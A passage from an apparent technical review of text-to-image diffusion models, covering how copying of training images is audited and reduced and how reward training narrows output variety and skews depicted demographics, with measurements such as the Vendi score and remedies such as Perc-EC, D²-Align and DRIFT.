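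Flagging a prompt also doesn't give auditors the original image. They can run a reverse image search, but this works only if the original is online. Auditors can't try captions they don't know, so an audit that finds no copies doesn't show that the model copies nothing. Even a developer's own audit gives only a lower bound on the number of copied images, because it covers only the images and captions on its list.

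The method may also work less well on distilled models. Guidance makes the steps unusually large, and many of these models run with it off.

### Prevention during training

Deduplication seems to help mainly against exact copying, which Zhao and colleagues describe as much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data. Template copying can still occur, as in the flooring pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on a deduplicated collection. Photographs of one room with different floors are not duplicates in the usual sense. A looser similarity threshold would remove more of them, but also more images that are only similar.

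Early stopping matters most for small fine-tuning sets, where copying begins after a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of images. In one of Majhi and Bagchi's experiments, two small models trained on 1,000 images for 100,000 steps produced 2 and 6 copies among 500 pictures. A third, trained for 300,000 steps, produced 24. A developer can save checkpoints during fine-tuning, run the held-out test on each, and release one saved before copying begins. Early stopping doesn't address images that the model memorised in pretraining.

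Unlearning is further training meant to stop a finished model from reproducing particular images. Zhao and colleagues are sceptical of it because each new set of images needs its own training run and supposedly removed material often resurfaces.

### Remedies during generation

Most recent research changes how the model generates images without changing its weights. Some methods adjust the prompt's embedding, the numbers that represent its meaning, until the prompt has less effect on the first denoising step. Others delay or reverse guidance in the early steps. A third approach changes attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word of the prompt affects each part of the image. Memorised prompts tend to concentrate attention on a few tokens (words or parts of words).

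*Steering Away from Memorization* (March 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small controller network that adjusts the prompt's embedding at every step, based on the partly denoised picture. The controller is rewarded when the final picture matches the prompt, subject to a constraint that the prompt's influence should stay below a level typical of memorised images. The constraint also covers future steps, because copying starts early. In one example, two steps of guidance out of 50 were enough to fix the memorised image.

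Average similarity to the training images was 0.23 with the constraint and 0.50 without it. But the policy meets it only on average, so the constraint may not hold for a particular prompt.

The researchers trained the controller on 430 memorised prompts, which took about 15 hours on one data-centre GPU. They then compared it with older remedies on MemBench's 3,000 prompts, none of which they had used for training. They measured prompt fidelity with the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt.

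| Remedy, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Similarity to training image (SSCD) | Prompt fidelity (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.503 | 0.301 |
| Adjusted prompt embedding | 0.209 | 0.300 |
| Rescaled attention | 0.218 | 0.294 |
| Changed guidance | 0.178 | 0.252 |
| Learned steering policy | 0.145 | 0.254 |

The steering policy reduced similarity the most, but prompt fidelity fell by about 15%. Adjusting the prompt embedding achieved most of the reduction with almost no loss of fidelity. The guidance method also made pictures from different prompts more alike, an effect not measured in these columns. On this test, the older embedding method looks like the best choice for most purposes. The steering policy did much better on the prompts it was trained on, with a similarity of 0.23 against 0.42 for the embedding method, but using its training prompts gives it an advantage.

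The researchers argue that a small fall in prompt fidelity is to be expected, because a copied training image fits its own caption and inflates the original score. The policy lowered prompt fidelity only from 0.312 to 0.308 on 1,000 ordinary captions, which gives this argument some support. The researchers also trained a controller for the larger model SDXL, which they had fine-tuned to copy. Similarity fell from 0.49 to 0.36 and prompt fidelity from 0.307 to 0.294, both smaller drops than with the smaller model.

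### Newer ways to change attention

The method from Zhao and colleagues, called GUARD, looks for tokens that receive far more attention than the rest and turns them down. At each step it combines three estimates of the noise:

$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + s\,(\epsilon^{+} - \epsilon_{\varnothing}) - r\,(\epsilon^{-} - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$

Here $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$ is the estimate without a prompt, $\epsilon^{-}$ the estimate with the ordinary prompt, and $\epsilon^{+}$ the estimate with the excessive attention turned down. The numbers $s$ and $r$ set how strongly the program moves towards $\epsilon^{+}$ and away from $\epsilon^{-}$.

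In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (November 2026), Lian, Cai and colleagues traced much of the copying to a handful of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They suppressed the three or four heads per layer that react most strongly to the prompt, and only in the first 4 of the model's 16 layers. Suppressing heads in all 16 layers cut similarity further, to 0.07 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but prompt fidelity fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

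Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, spread attention across neighbouring tokens and then strengthen the words of the prompt. In their tests, this strengthening made images follow the prompt more closely without bringing the copies back. They also tested the direction and strength of guidance separately. Changing only the direction lowered similarity from 0.55 to 0.34, while changing only the strength lowered it to 0.50, so weakening guidance is not a good substitute for changing its direction.

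| Method and model | Similarity, before → after | Prompt fidelity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, exact copies, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.875 → 0.079 | 0.346 → 0.266 |
| Same method, template copies, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.776 → 0.517 | 0.219 → 0.186 |
| Same method, template copies, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.735 → 0.193 | 0.215 → 0.183 |
| Lian and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.512 → 0.158 | 0.301 → 0.259 |
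| Same method, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.631 → 0.266 | 0.295 → 0.273 |
| Joo and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.547 → 0.209 | 0.303 → 0.269 |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the prompts differ. Zhao and colleagues kept only strongly memorised images, those with scores above 0.7. Among settings that kept prompt fidelity within 15% of a reference value, they chose those with the lowest similarity, so the comparison included a noticeable loss of fidelity by design.

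Template copies were harder to suppress than exact ones, at least on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Joo and colleagues' method cut template copies from 39% to 20% of pictures on DeepFloyd IF, a different kind of model.

Applying a remedy only when a detector flags the prompt protects ordinary users from the loss of quality. When Joo and colleagues tried this with a detector set to a 5% false alarm rate, quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed. However, similarity on memorised prompts fell only to 0.35, compared with 0.21 when they treated every prompt.

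### What the audit shows about older remedies

Majhi and Bagchi repeated their audit with each of several older remedies switched on, regenerating the control pictures each time. They counted how many of the 61 benchmark images the audit certified and how many had at least one picture scoring above the 0.5 threshold.

| Remedy | Certified by the audit | Flagged by the 0.5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 |
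| Random words added to the prompt | 11 | 22 |
| Random numbers added to the prompt | 10 | 22 |
| Rescaled attention | 6 | 17 |
| Adjusted prompt embedding, mild | 0 | 21 |
| Adjusted prompt embedding, strong | 0 | 9 |

Most of these remedies roughly halve copying under the fixed rule and remove between two thirds and all of it under the audit. The decrease itself is well established, because the typical similarity of all 36 certified images fell under every remedy while the controls barely changed.

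But the audit used the median, which makes the remedies look better than they are. With the mild embedding adjustment, the audit certified no copies, yet 21 images still appeared, typically in about 8% of the pictures. At that rate, a user who generates ten pictures has a 57% chance of getting at least one copy. The calibrated maximum would be a better test of the remedies, but Majhi and Bagchi didn't apply it to them.

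Huang and colleagues also adapted their detector to prevent memorisation. The method pulls unusually large steps back into the normal range and adds only about 0.01 seconds per picture. They report that no pictures were memorised afterwards, but they counted a picture as memorised only if it scored above 0.5. Majhi and Bagchi's audit certified images with median scores as low as 0.20, so that threshold could miss weaker copying.

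### Remedies that users can leave out

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can omit every remedy applied during generation. The changes to embeddings, guidance and attention are a few lines of code in the program that runs the model, and the steering policy is a separate network. Without them, the model produces the same copies as before. Only deduplication, early stopping and unlearning affect the weights that people download.

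The generation-time remedies are still worth including in the released code. Most users aren't trying to extract training data, and having the remedies on by default will keep many of them from accidentally publishing somebody else's photograph. The remedies won't stop someone who wants the original images, so a developer who fine-tunes on private images has to prevent copying during training. For the same reason, the audit before a release should run with all of these remedies switched off.

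## Why reward training reduces variety, and how to measure it

Reinforcement learning with a reward model often makes a text-to-image model produce much the same picture from every seed, even if it copies none of its training images. This happens because the reward model scores each picture separately. Fifty copies of one portrait get the same total reward as fifty different portraits with equal scores, and a higher total than fifty different portraits that score slightly lower.

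### How Flow-GRPO changes a model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe a training loop with four steps.

1. The program generates a group of images from one prompt. It adds fresh noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. It takes 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40 to save time.
2. The reward model scores each image.
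3. The program subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage:

$A_i = \dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$

4. Training changes the weights so that the denoising steps behind images with a positive advantage become more likely, and those behind images with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each change, called clipping, keeps one group from pulling the model too far.

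If four images score 20, 21, 22 and 23, the mean is 21.5 and the standard deviation about 1.1, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Scores of 21.50, 21.51, 21.52 and 21.53 would give exactly the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation is useful because some prompts produce a much wider range of scores than others. But when a group's images are all about equally good, it also makes a trivial bias in the reward model, such as a preference for warmer light, push the text-to-image model as hard as a real difference in quality would.

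Reward training is very effective at increasing whatever is rewarded. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on rewards based on GenEval's checks, the model's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%.

### What the KL penalty does

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The objective then becomes

$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,c)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$

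Here $p_\theta$ is the distribution of images that the model produces for the prompt $c$, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $p_\theta$ has moved from $p_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is optional, and the generic algorithm in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves it out.

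As *Beyond the Dirac Delta* sets out, the distribution that maximises this objective is

$p^{*}(x \mid c) = \dfrac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\; e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each image by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

If a model draws modern and traditional rooms equally often for the prompt "a living room", and modern rooms score 1 point higher, then after training it draws modern rooms $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as traditional ones.

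| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Modern rooms | Traditional rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The Bradley–Terry model described earlier gives the same 73% for a 1-point lead. So if the reward model's scores follow that scale, a model trained with $\beta = 1$ draws each kind of room about as often as people prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the kind that 27% of people prefer almost never appears. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the output narrows to the highest-scoring image.

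If modern and traditional rooms scored the same, the formula would keep them equally common at any $\beta$. In theory, then, training preserves variety that doesn't affect the reward. In practice, training may not reach this optimum, because the penalty acts only on images that the current model generates. Once traditional rooms become so rare that none appear in a group, that update does nothing to restore them.

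Liu and colleagues saw the collapse when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without the penalty. The images converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical results. Quality measures did not reveal this loss of variety, and the average aesthetic score rose from 5.39 to 6.15.

They report that with the penalty, the model kept its variety and reached almost the same PickScore (23.31, compared with 23.41 without it), though training took longer. But they illustrated the variety with example images and didn't measure it. Later measurements suggest that at commonly used weights, the penalty prevents only part of the loss of variety.

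### Why entropy doesn't reveal the collapse

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often detect a loss of variety by tracking entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next choice is. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* why this doesn't work for flow models.

During Flow-GRPO training, each denoising step has the form

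$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c) + \sigma_t \sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon$

The network determines the mean $\mu_\theta$, the point that the step aims for. The program then adds random noise $\epsilon$, and a fixed schedule sets its strength through $\sigma_t$ and the step size $\Delta t$. The entropy of the step depends only on that strength and on $d$, the number of values in the latent:

$H_t = \dfrac{d}{2}\left(1 + \log(2\pi\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t)\right)$

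The weights $\theta$ don't appear in this formula, so training can't change the entropy. Suppose a model used to turn half of all starting noises into images of beaches and half into images of mountains, and after training it turns all of them into images of beaches. It still adds the same amount of noise at each step, so the measured entropy is unchanged even though the model no longer produces mountains.

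Tan and colleagues also explain why the model tends to settle on the beach. If we ignore clipping, each update moves the model towards a target distribution that gives extra weight to high-scoring images. The distance to this target is measured by the reverse KL divergence, which is asymmetric. If the target contains two equally common kinds of image, a model that reproduces one perfectly and drops the other has a divergence of only $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The divergence can be far larger for a model that draws images the target almost never contains. The penalty for concentrating on one good kind of image is therefore fairly small.

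The mistake also compounds, because each new target is built from images the current model produces. In their training runs, image variety and the spread of rewards within a group both shrank over time, while entropy stayed nearly flat.

### The Vendi score

A useful measure of variety has to be based on the finished images. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) borrowed a measure from ecology, where researchers describe a population by its effective number of species. If a forest has ten species but nearly all its trees belong to one of them, its effective number is close to 1.

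To apply this to $n$ images, a program first uses an image-recognition network to turn each image into a list of numbers, known as its features. It then fills an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarity between every pair of images, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$ are never negative and add up to 1, so the program can treat them like the shares of different species. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

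$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$

For two images with a similarity of 0.8, the matrix is

$\dfrac{K}{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$

Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of about 0.325 and a Vendi score of about 1.38. Two identical images would score 1, and two completely different images would score 2. For $n$ images, the score runs from 1 to $n$.

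The Vendi score separates varied sets better than the average pairwise difference, which is simpler but barely changes once a set is fairly varied. In a large set divided equally among completely different kinds of image, the average difference between two randomly drawn images is 0.5 with two kinds, 0.75 with four and about 0.88 with eight, while the Vendi scores are 2, 4 and 8.

Very different sets of images can still get the same score. A set with 90 copies of one picture and 10 copies of a completely different one also has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so it too scores 1.38, although it looks nothing like a pair of similar images. A tester therefore needs to look at the images too. Friedman and Dieng add that the score should accompany a measure of quality, since it doesn't measure how good the images are. A model that produced bad images could score very well if each were bad in a different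 way.

The score also depends on the features and the number of images. Ten images can't score more than 10, however varied they are, so testers should use the same number of images for each checkpoint they compare. They should also calculate the score for each prompt separately and then average. If a model produced one fixed picture for each of 85 prompts, the pooled images could score as high as 85, even though each prompt would score 1 on its own.

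The computation needed for a test of this kind is rarely a problem. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the computation for the main step grows with the cube of the number of images, which is trivial for a hundred images. For much larger sets, Friedman and Dieng describe a shortcut that uses a matrix whose size depends on the number of features rather than the number of images.

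### How much variety models lose

Tan and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, using PickScore as the reward. They generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and calculated Vendi scores with features from DINO, a general image-recognition network. They ran the same test on several other models.

| Model | Post-training, as Tan and colleagues list it | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | None | 8.50 |
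| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | DPO | 6.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | DPO | 5.53 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Unknown | 5.14 |
| FLUX.1-dev after Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | Reinforcement learning | 3.64 |
| FLUX.1-dev after Flow-GRPO | Reinforcement learning | 2.82 |
| Qwen-Image | DPO and reinforcement learning | 2.77 |

Flow-GRPO cut FLUX.1-dev's Vendi score by 45%, from 5.14 to 2.82. Adding a KL penalty prevented about a third of that loss but removed more than half of the gain in PickScore. Rewarding ordinary entropy left the Vendi score at 2.74, no better than Flow-GRPO alone, as the theory predicts.

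The measured loss of variety depends heavily on the choice of features. With features from PickScore itself, measured variety fell only from 1.15 to 1.09, which a developer could easily dismiss. By that measure, FLUX.1-dev's images were nearly all alike even before training.

The table does not isolate the effect of post-training, because the models also differ in their data, size, text encoders and recommended settings. The model listed with no post-training has the highest score, and Qwen-Image, which had both DPO and reinforcement learning, has the lowest. But the two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 have the same entry for post-training and still differ by 1.25 points. A model may also score lower because it follows prompts better. For a prompt such as "a red cube on a blue sphere", a weak model will produce many different wrong arrangements, and the Vendi score counts those mistakes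 as variety.

Only the comparison between FLUX.1-dev and its reward-trained versions isolates the effect of reward training. Even there, FLUX.1-dev is not a purely pretrained starting point, because it had already undergone some undisclosed post-training.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports that training with GRPO on PickScore lowered the Vendi score from 72.7 to 36.2 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 79.0 to 36.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with margins of error under 1 point. The scale differs from that of Tan and colleagues because the test set-up was different, but the scores again fell by about half. With a KL penalty, the scores were 39.1 and 43.7, so most of the loss remained.

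### When prompts no longer restore variety

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user who keeps getting the same face can get a different one by asking for it. They call a model's convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring images "preference mode collapse", and built a benchmark of 3,200 prompts called DivGenBench to measure it. Most of the prompts explicitly request variety by naming ages, ethnicities and facial features, classic styles of painting, or particular kinds of lighting and colour. Others ask for a certain number of objects and leave the arrangement open.

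The benchmark has a separate measure for each of its four subjects:

- For faces, it calculates the average similarity between every pair of faces.
- For style, it finds the painting closest to each generated image and estimates how much of a large art collection the model covers.
- For layout, it measures how little the objects overlap in position between images from the same prompt.
- For tone, it adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

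Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with Flow-GRPO and with DanceGRPO, a related method.

| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | After DanceGRPO | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Coverage of styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Variety of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Variety of tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

In the paper's examples, both trained models produced nearly identical faces for prompts describing different people, and a bright, uniform look for prompts asking for dark or black-and-white pictures. The models had therefore lost so much variety that they failed to follow instructions. The Flow-GRPO version's GenEval score also fell from 0.663 to 0.517, while its score on the training reward rose from 0.310 to 0.367.

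Twenty evaluators also noticed the difference when they compared sets of images from five models and chose the set that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the original FLUX.1-dev 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7% of the time.

The KL formula explains why a model's images become less varied, and the reward model determines which kind of image it converges on. HPS-v2.1 gives high scores to smooth, glossy images. Chen and colleagues show an oily, overworked picture that scored well for a prompt asking for minimalism. They also found that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy image lowered the image's score.

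Chen and colleagues were promoting their own training method, and they took the Flow-GRPO settings from a configuration for a different reward, PickScore, so a better-tuned run might have lost less variety. Reward training also does not always cause severe collapse. When Chen and colleagues added a second reward for matching the prompt, Flow-GRPO's faces were about as varied as those of the original model, though its range of styles was still narrower.

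### Whose faces disappear

The effects are more serious when the reward model favours some groups of people over others. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this with the noise-optimisation method described earlier, using prompts such as "photo of a doctor" that don't mention race or gender. They searched for starting noise that made the model draw a person from a particular group, such as Black women. Then they adjusted the noise to raise the reward and checked whether the person still appeared to belong to that group.

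The researchers classified each image by comparing it with average features from portraits in the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. The categories therefore describe how a classifier labels a generated person's appearance.

With HPS as the reward, 89.2% of the images that first showed a non-White person were classified as showing a White person afterwards, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. The vast majority of images of White people still showed White people. With ImageReward, more than 39% of images of women became images of men.

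When the team lowered the reward instead, the non-White groups largely kept their classification. This makes it less likely that any change to the noise returns the model to its default person. But the starting points were artificial, since an optimiser had found them, and a change in lighting or style could also have affected the classifier. As with the sexualisation results, the model's weights did not change.

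Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of existing images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average, even for unflattering descriptions such as "dishonest". For prompts about occupations, the gap between women's and men's scores tended to follow women's share of that job in the United States. But men scored higher in a substantial number of jobs that women mostly do, while women didn't score higher in jobs that men mostly do.

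Switching reward models doesn't necessarily avoid these problems. PickScore did worst on sexualised images, but HPS caused the strongest shift towards White faces.

There is some direct evidence from a trained model. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward at Pinterest and measured the skin tones of the people it drew. A classifier sorted the images into four tones, and the team calculated the distance from an even split:

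$\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{4}\left(s_a - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2}$

where $s_a$ is the share of images with tone $a$. The result is 0 for an even split and about 0.87 if every person has the same tone. It rose from 0.567 to 0.659 after training. For a single set of images in which the three less common tones were equally frequent, this would mean a rise in the most common tone from about 74% to 82%. Training on human preferences thus made an already strong imbalance worse, but the change was far smaller than the noise experiments might suggest.

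### Is lost variety a safety problem?

One reason to treat loss of variety as a safety problem is that a narrower model can leave people out. If someone asks for a picture of a judge or a dentist and nearly always gets a light-skinned man, the model reinforces a stereotype nobody asked for. Users may not always be able to fix this by specifying what they want, because the collapsed models in the DivGenBench results ignored some of those specifications.

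When an open-weight model loses variety, many products and add-ons built on it can inherit the same narrow defaults. But users can also switch to an older model with more variety or fine-tune the released one, which they can't do with most closed services.

Narrow output can also become training data. The makers of HPS, for example, collected human preferences on images from ten generators. If those generators all draw similar people, annotators choose from a narrower range of images, and the next reward model learns from those choices. Abdel Magid and colleagues warn that biases could compound as people use more synthetic images. This is plausible, but no experiment described here trained a second model on the output of a collapsed one, so the size of the effect is unknown. Developers that remove AI-generated images from their pretraining data, such as Krea and MOSI.AI, should be less exposed.

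A third concern is that losing variety can make safety tests less precise. These tests often use several seeds per prompt, but if a model gives almost the same image for every seed, 16 seeds provide little more information than one. The tester then needs more prompts to measure the unsafe rate with the same precision.

Much of the variety that models lose has nothing to do with safety. For example, nobody is harmed if a model always puts the sofa on the left. Someone who wants one attractive living room may not care that the next fifty would look the same, and a developer could reasonably treat the sameness as a quality flaw, like blurry text or extra fingers.

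The evidence doesn't settle whether better pictures make up for the lost variety. After Flow-GRPO, FLUX.1-dev scored higher on all six quality measures that Tan and colleagues used, and some of the variety it lost may have been variety in its mistakes. However, one of those measures was the training reward, and several others are reward models that may share its biases. The preference data can't show that people accept the trade either, because nobody asks the annotators whether they would still like the winning picture if the model produced it every time.

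Reward training also seems to worsen the imbalance more than necessary. When Zhang and colleagues trained one model on three rewards at once, including one for a balanced range of skin tones, the distance from an even split fell to 0.499, below its value before training. The model still kept about 84% of the gain in ImageReward. If developers can get most of the gain without worsening the imbalance, it is hard to defend a worse imbalance as necessary for quality.

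It probably makes most sense to treat a loss of variety as a safety matter when it affects how the model depicts people, or when others are likely to train on its images, and as a quality matter otherwise. The Vendi score can't distinguish these cases, because a model could score well with images of people who all have the same skin tone, as long as their clothes and backgrounds vary. Measuring skin tone alone isn't enough either, since a model could produce a perfectly even split by repeating four faces. For prompts about people, a developer therefore has to measure apparent age, gender and skin tone separately at each checkpoint, as well as the Vendi score.

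## Keeping variety during post-training

A team that sees variety falling during reward training can stop earlier, penalise movement away from the starting model more heavily, change the reward, or change how the reward updates the weights. If the model has already collapsed, the team can repair it with a little more training or make the pictures differ more from each other at generation. Most of these remedies reduce quality somewhat.

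### Stopping earlier, or turning the training down

The simplest remedy is to save checkpoints during reward training and release an earlier one. How much improvement the team loses by doing this depends on the skill. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, examined Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO training on GenEval's checks. For five of the six GenEval skills, including counting and colours, training mostly made the model do reliably what it could already do sometimes. Generating eight images with the original model and using the reward's detector to pick the best one recovered 90% of the improvement. This takes eight times the computing per picture but does not change the model's own variety.

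The original model placed objects as requested ("a cup left of an umbrella") in 16% of images, compared with 94% for the trained model. Even taking the best of 128 attempts by the original model gave a success rate below 94%. In a smaller run that trained only on such prompts, success with familiar objects rose from 17% to just 24% after 26,000 images, but reached 53% after 78,000. A team that stops training early to keep variety may therefore miss abilities that develop only with longer training.

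If the reward training produced a LoRA, the team can instead scale it down, with no further training:

$W = W_0 + \lambda\,\Delta W$

Here $W_0$ is the original weights, $\Delta W$ is the LoRA's changes, and $\lambda$ is the LoRA's strength, between 0 and 1. At half strength, 59% of the position images were correct. At full strength, the average distance between images from the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24, partly because there were fewer wrong images. The team should also measure variety at each strength.

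### A stronger KL penalty

The KL penalty can greatly reduce the gain in reward when the reward is a learned preference model. In the FLUX.1-dev experiment by Tan and colleagues, it prevented about a third of the loss of variety but removed more than half of the gain in PickScore. Chen and colleagues add that finding a good weight for the penalty takes trial and error.

With GenEval's fixed rules as the reward, the penalty barely reduced accuracy. Zhang and Liu compared two released checkpoints and found 91% of images correct with the penalty and 92% without it. Without the penalty, every image took on the same pale background, and ten of the 553 prompts became clearly worse, compared with one when it was used. The small difference in accuracy makes sense because a correct count can't be improved, whereas a preference score can keep rising as images drift towards what the scorer rewards.

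### Paying for variety in the reward

Tan and colleagues add a bonus for what they call perceptual entropy. Their method, Perc-EC, measures how much the random noise in Flow-GRPO's training steps changes the picture as an image-recognition network sees it. At each step, the program decodes two latents into pixels, the noisy one and the point that the model was aiming for, and compares their features:

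$\tilde r = r(x_0, c) + \lambda\;\text{mean}_t\,\dfrac{\lVert \phi(x_{t-1}) - \phi(\mu_t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}$

where $\phi$ stands for decoding and feature extraction, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. (A constant drops out when Flow-GRPO subtracts the group's mean.) The bonus is a proxy, since it never compares the finished pictures with one another.

A variant called Perc-VC subtracts the size of the noise, so that unusually large noise alone does not raise an image's reward. Adding either quantity to the training loss as a separate term made training unstable, so both are part of the reward, where group normalisation applies to them as it does to the quality score. Perc-EC adds about 1% to the training time when PickScore's own encoder extracts the features.

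The table shows results with that encoder. The third column gives the share of Flow-GRPO's gain in PickScore that each setting keeps. These shares are approximate because the published scores have only three decimals. The Vendi scores use DINO features.

| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | Share of gain kept | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.226 | – | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 100% | 2.82 |
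| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 41% | 3.64 |
| Perc-EC, weight 0.05 | 0.240 | 82% | 4.10 |
| Perc-EC, weight 0.10 | 0.235 | 53% | 6.41 |
| Perc-VC, weight 0.03 | 0.246 | 118% | 3.61 |
| Perc-VC, weight 0.10 | 0.240 | 82% | 5.44 |

To choose a setting, a team can first discard any that another setting beats on both PickScore and variety. This rules out the KL penalty, because Perc-EC at either weight does better on both. It also rules out plain Flow-GRPO, which Perc-VC at 0.03 beats on both. The team can then set a minimum for one measure and pick the remaining setting that scores best on the other. If the team wants to keep at least 80% of the gain in PickScore, the best choice is Perc-VC at 0.10. If half the gain is enough, Perc-EC at 0.10 gives more variety.

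The comparison can change with the quality measure used. Perc-EC at 0.05 and Perc-VC at 0.10 tie on PickScore, but Perc-EC scores higher on all five other quality measures. Tan and colleagues' overall score is a poor guide here because it gives quality and variety equal weight and rescales each measure between the worst and best methods in the comparison, so adding another method could reorder the rest.

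People noticed the extra variety. Twenty volunteers compared sets of images from Perc-EC and Flow-GRPO without knowing which was which. They judged Perc-EC's images more varied 82% of the time. The two were close on quality, with volunteers favouring Perc-EC 38% of the time and Flow-GRPO 43%.

### Correcting the reward model's taste

Chen and colleagues try to correct the bias that drives the collapse, without adding variety to the reward. HPS-v2.1 scores a picture by the angle between the picture's vector and the prompt's vector. The effect of adding "realistic" to a prompt, described earlier, suggested that shifting the prompt's vector could offset the scorer's bias. Their method, D²-Align, learns the shift instead of relying on a hand-picked word.

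First, with the image model frozen, the program learns a correction vector $b$. It shifts the prompt's vector $e$ both ways, rescales each result to length 1 to get $e_+$ and $e_-$, and then goes beyond $e_+$:

$\tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad \omega = 1.5$

Training first adjusts $b$ to maximise the scores of pictures from the frozen original model against $\tilde e$. It then freezes $b$ and trains the image model on the corrected scores. Because $b$ is fitted to the original model's pictures, the correction presumably reduces the incentive to move away from them.

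| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 (the training reward) | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 | 1.771 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Coverage of styles | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.253 |

D²-Align was also slightly ahead of the original model on variety of layout and tone. These results are impressive, especially as the method didn't train on any of the variety measures. But the same team designed the method and the benchmark, and the benchmark's prompts mostly ask for variety by name, so it is a weaker test of what the model draws when a prompt leaves the choice open.

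### Changing the update

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* proposes a method called DRIFT that changes the training loop in three places. It generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains on the half that lie closest together, which tends to remove the extreme scores that sharpen a model fastest. It adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training, strongest in the early denoising steps that settle the composition. And it gives each image a bonus for differing from the rest of its group, with a cap to discourage freakish outliers. The program normalises the two rewards separately and then adds the advantages:

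$\tilde A = A + \lambda A_{\text{variety}}$

The paper gives a proof that the bonus leaves the best possible policy unchanged. This conclusion is hard to accept because, by the paper's own derivation, the bonus for a whole run depends on how different the final image is. Such a bonus changes which images training favours, which is presumably why it works.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the reward, DRIFT reached a Vendi score of 44.9, only slightly above the 43.7 with a KL penalty. Its reward was much higher, at 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 with the penalty and 0.59 for plain GRPO. The gap with plain GRPO is surprising, because plain GRPO optimises only the reward while DRIFT also has a second goal. Perhaps the plain run stopped improving once its images had become too similar to learn from.

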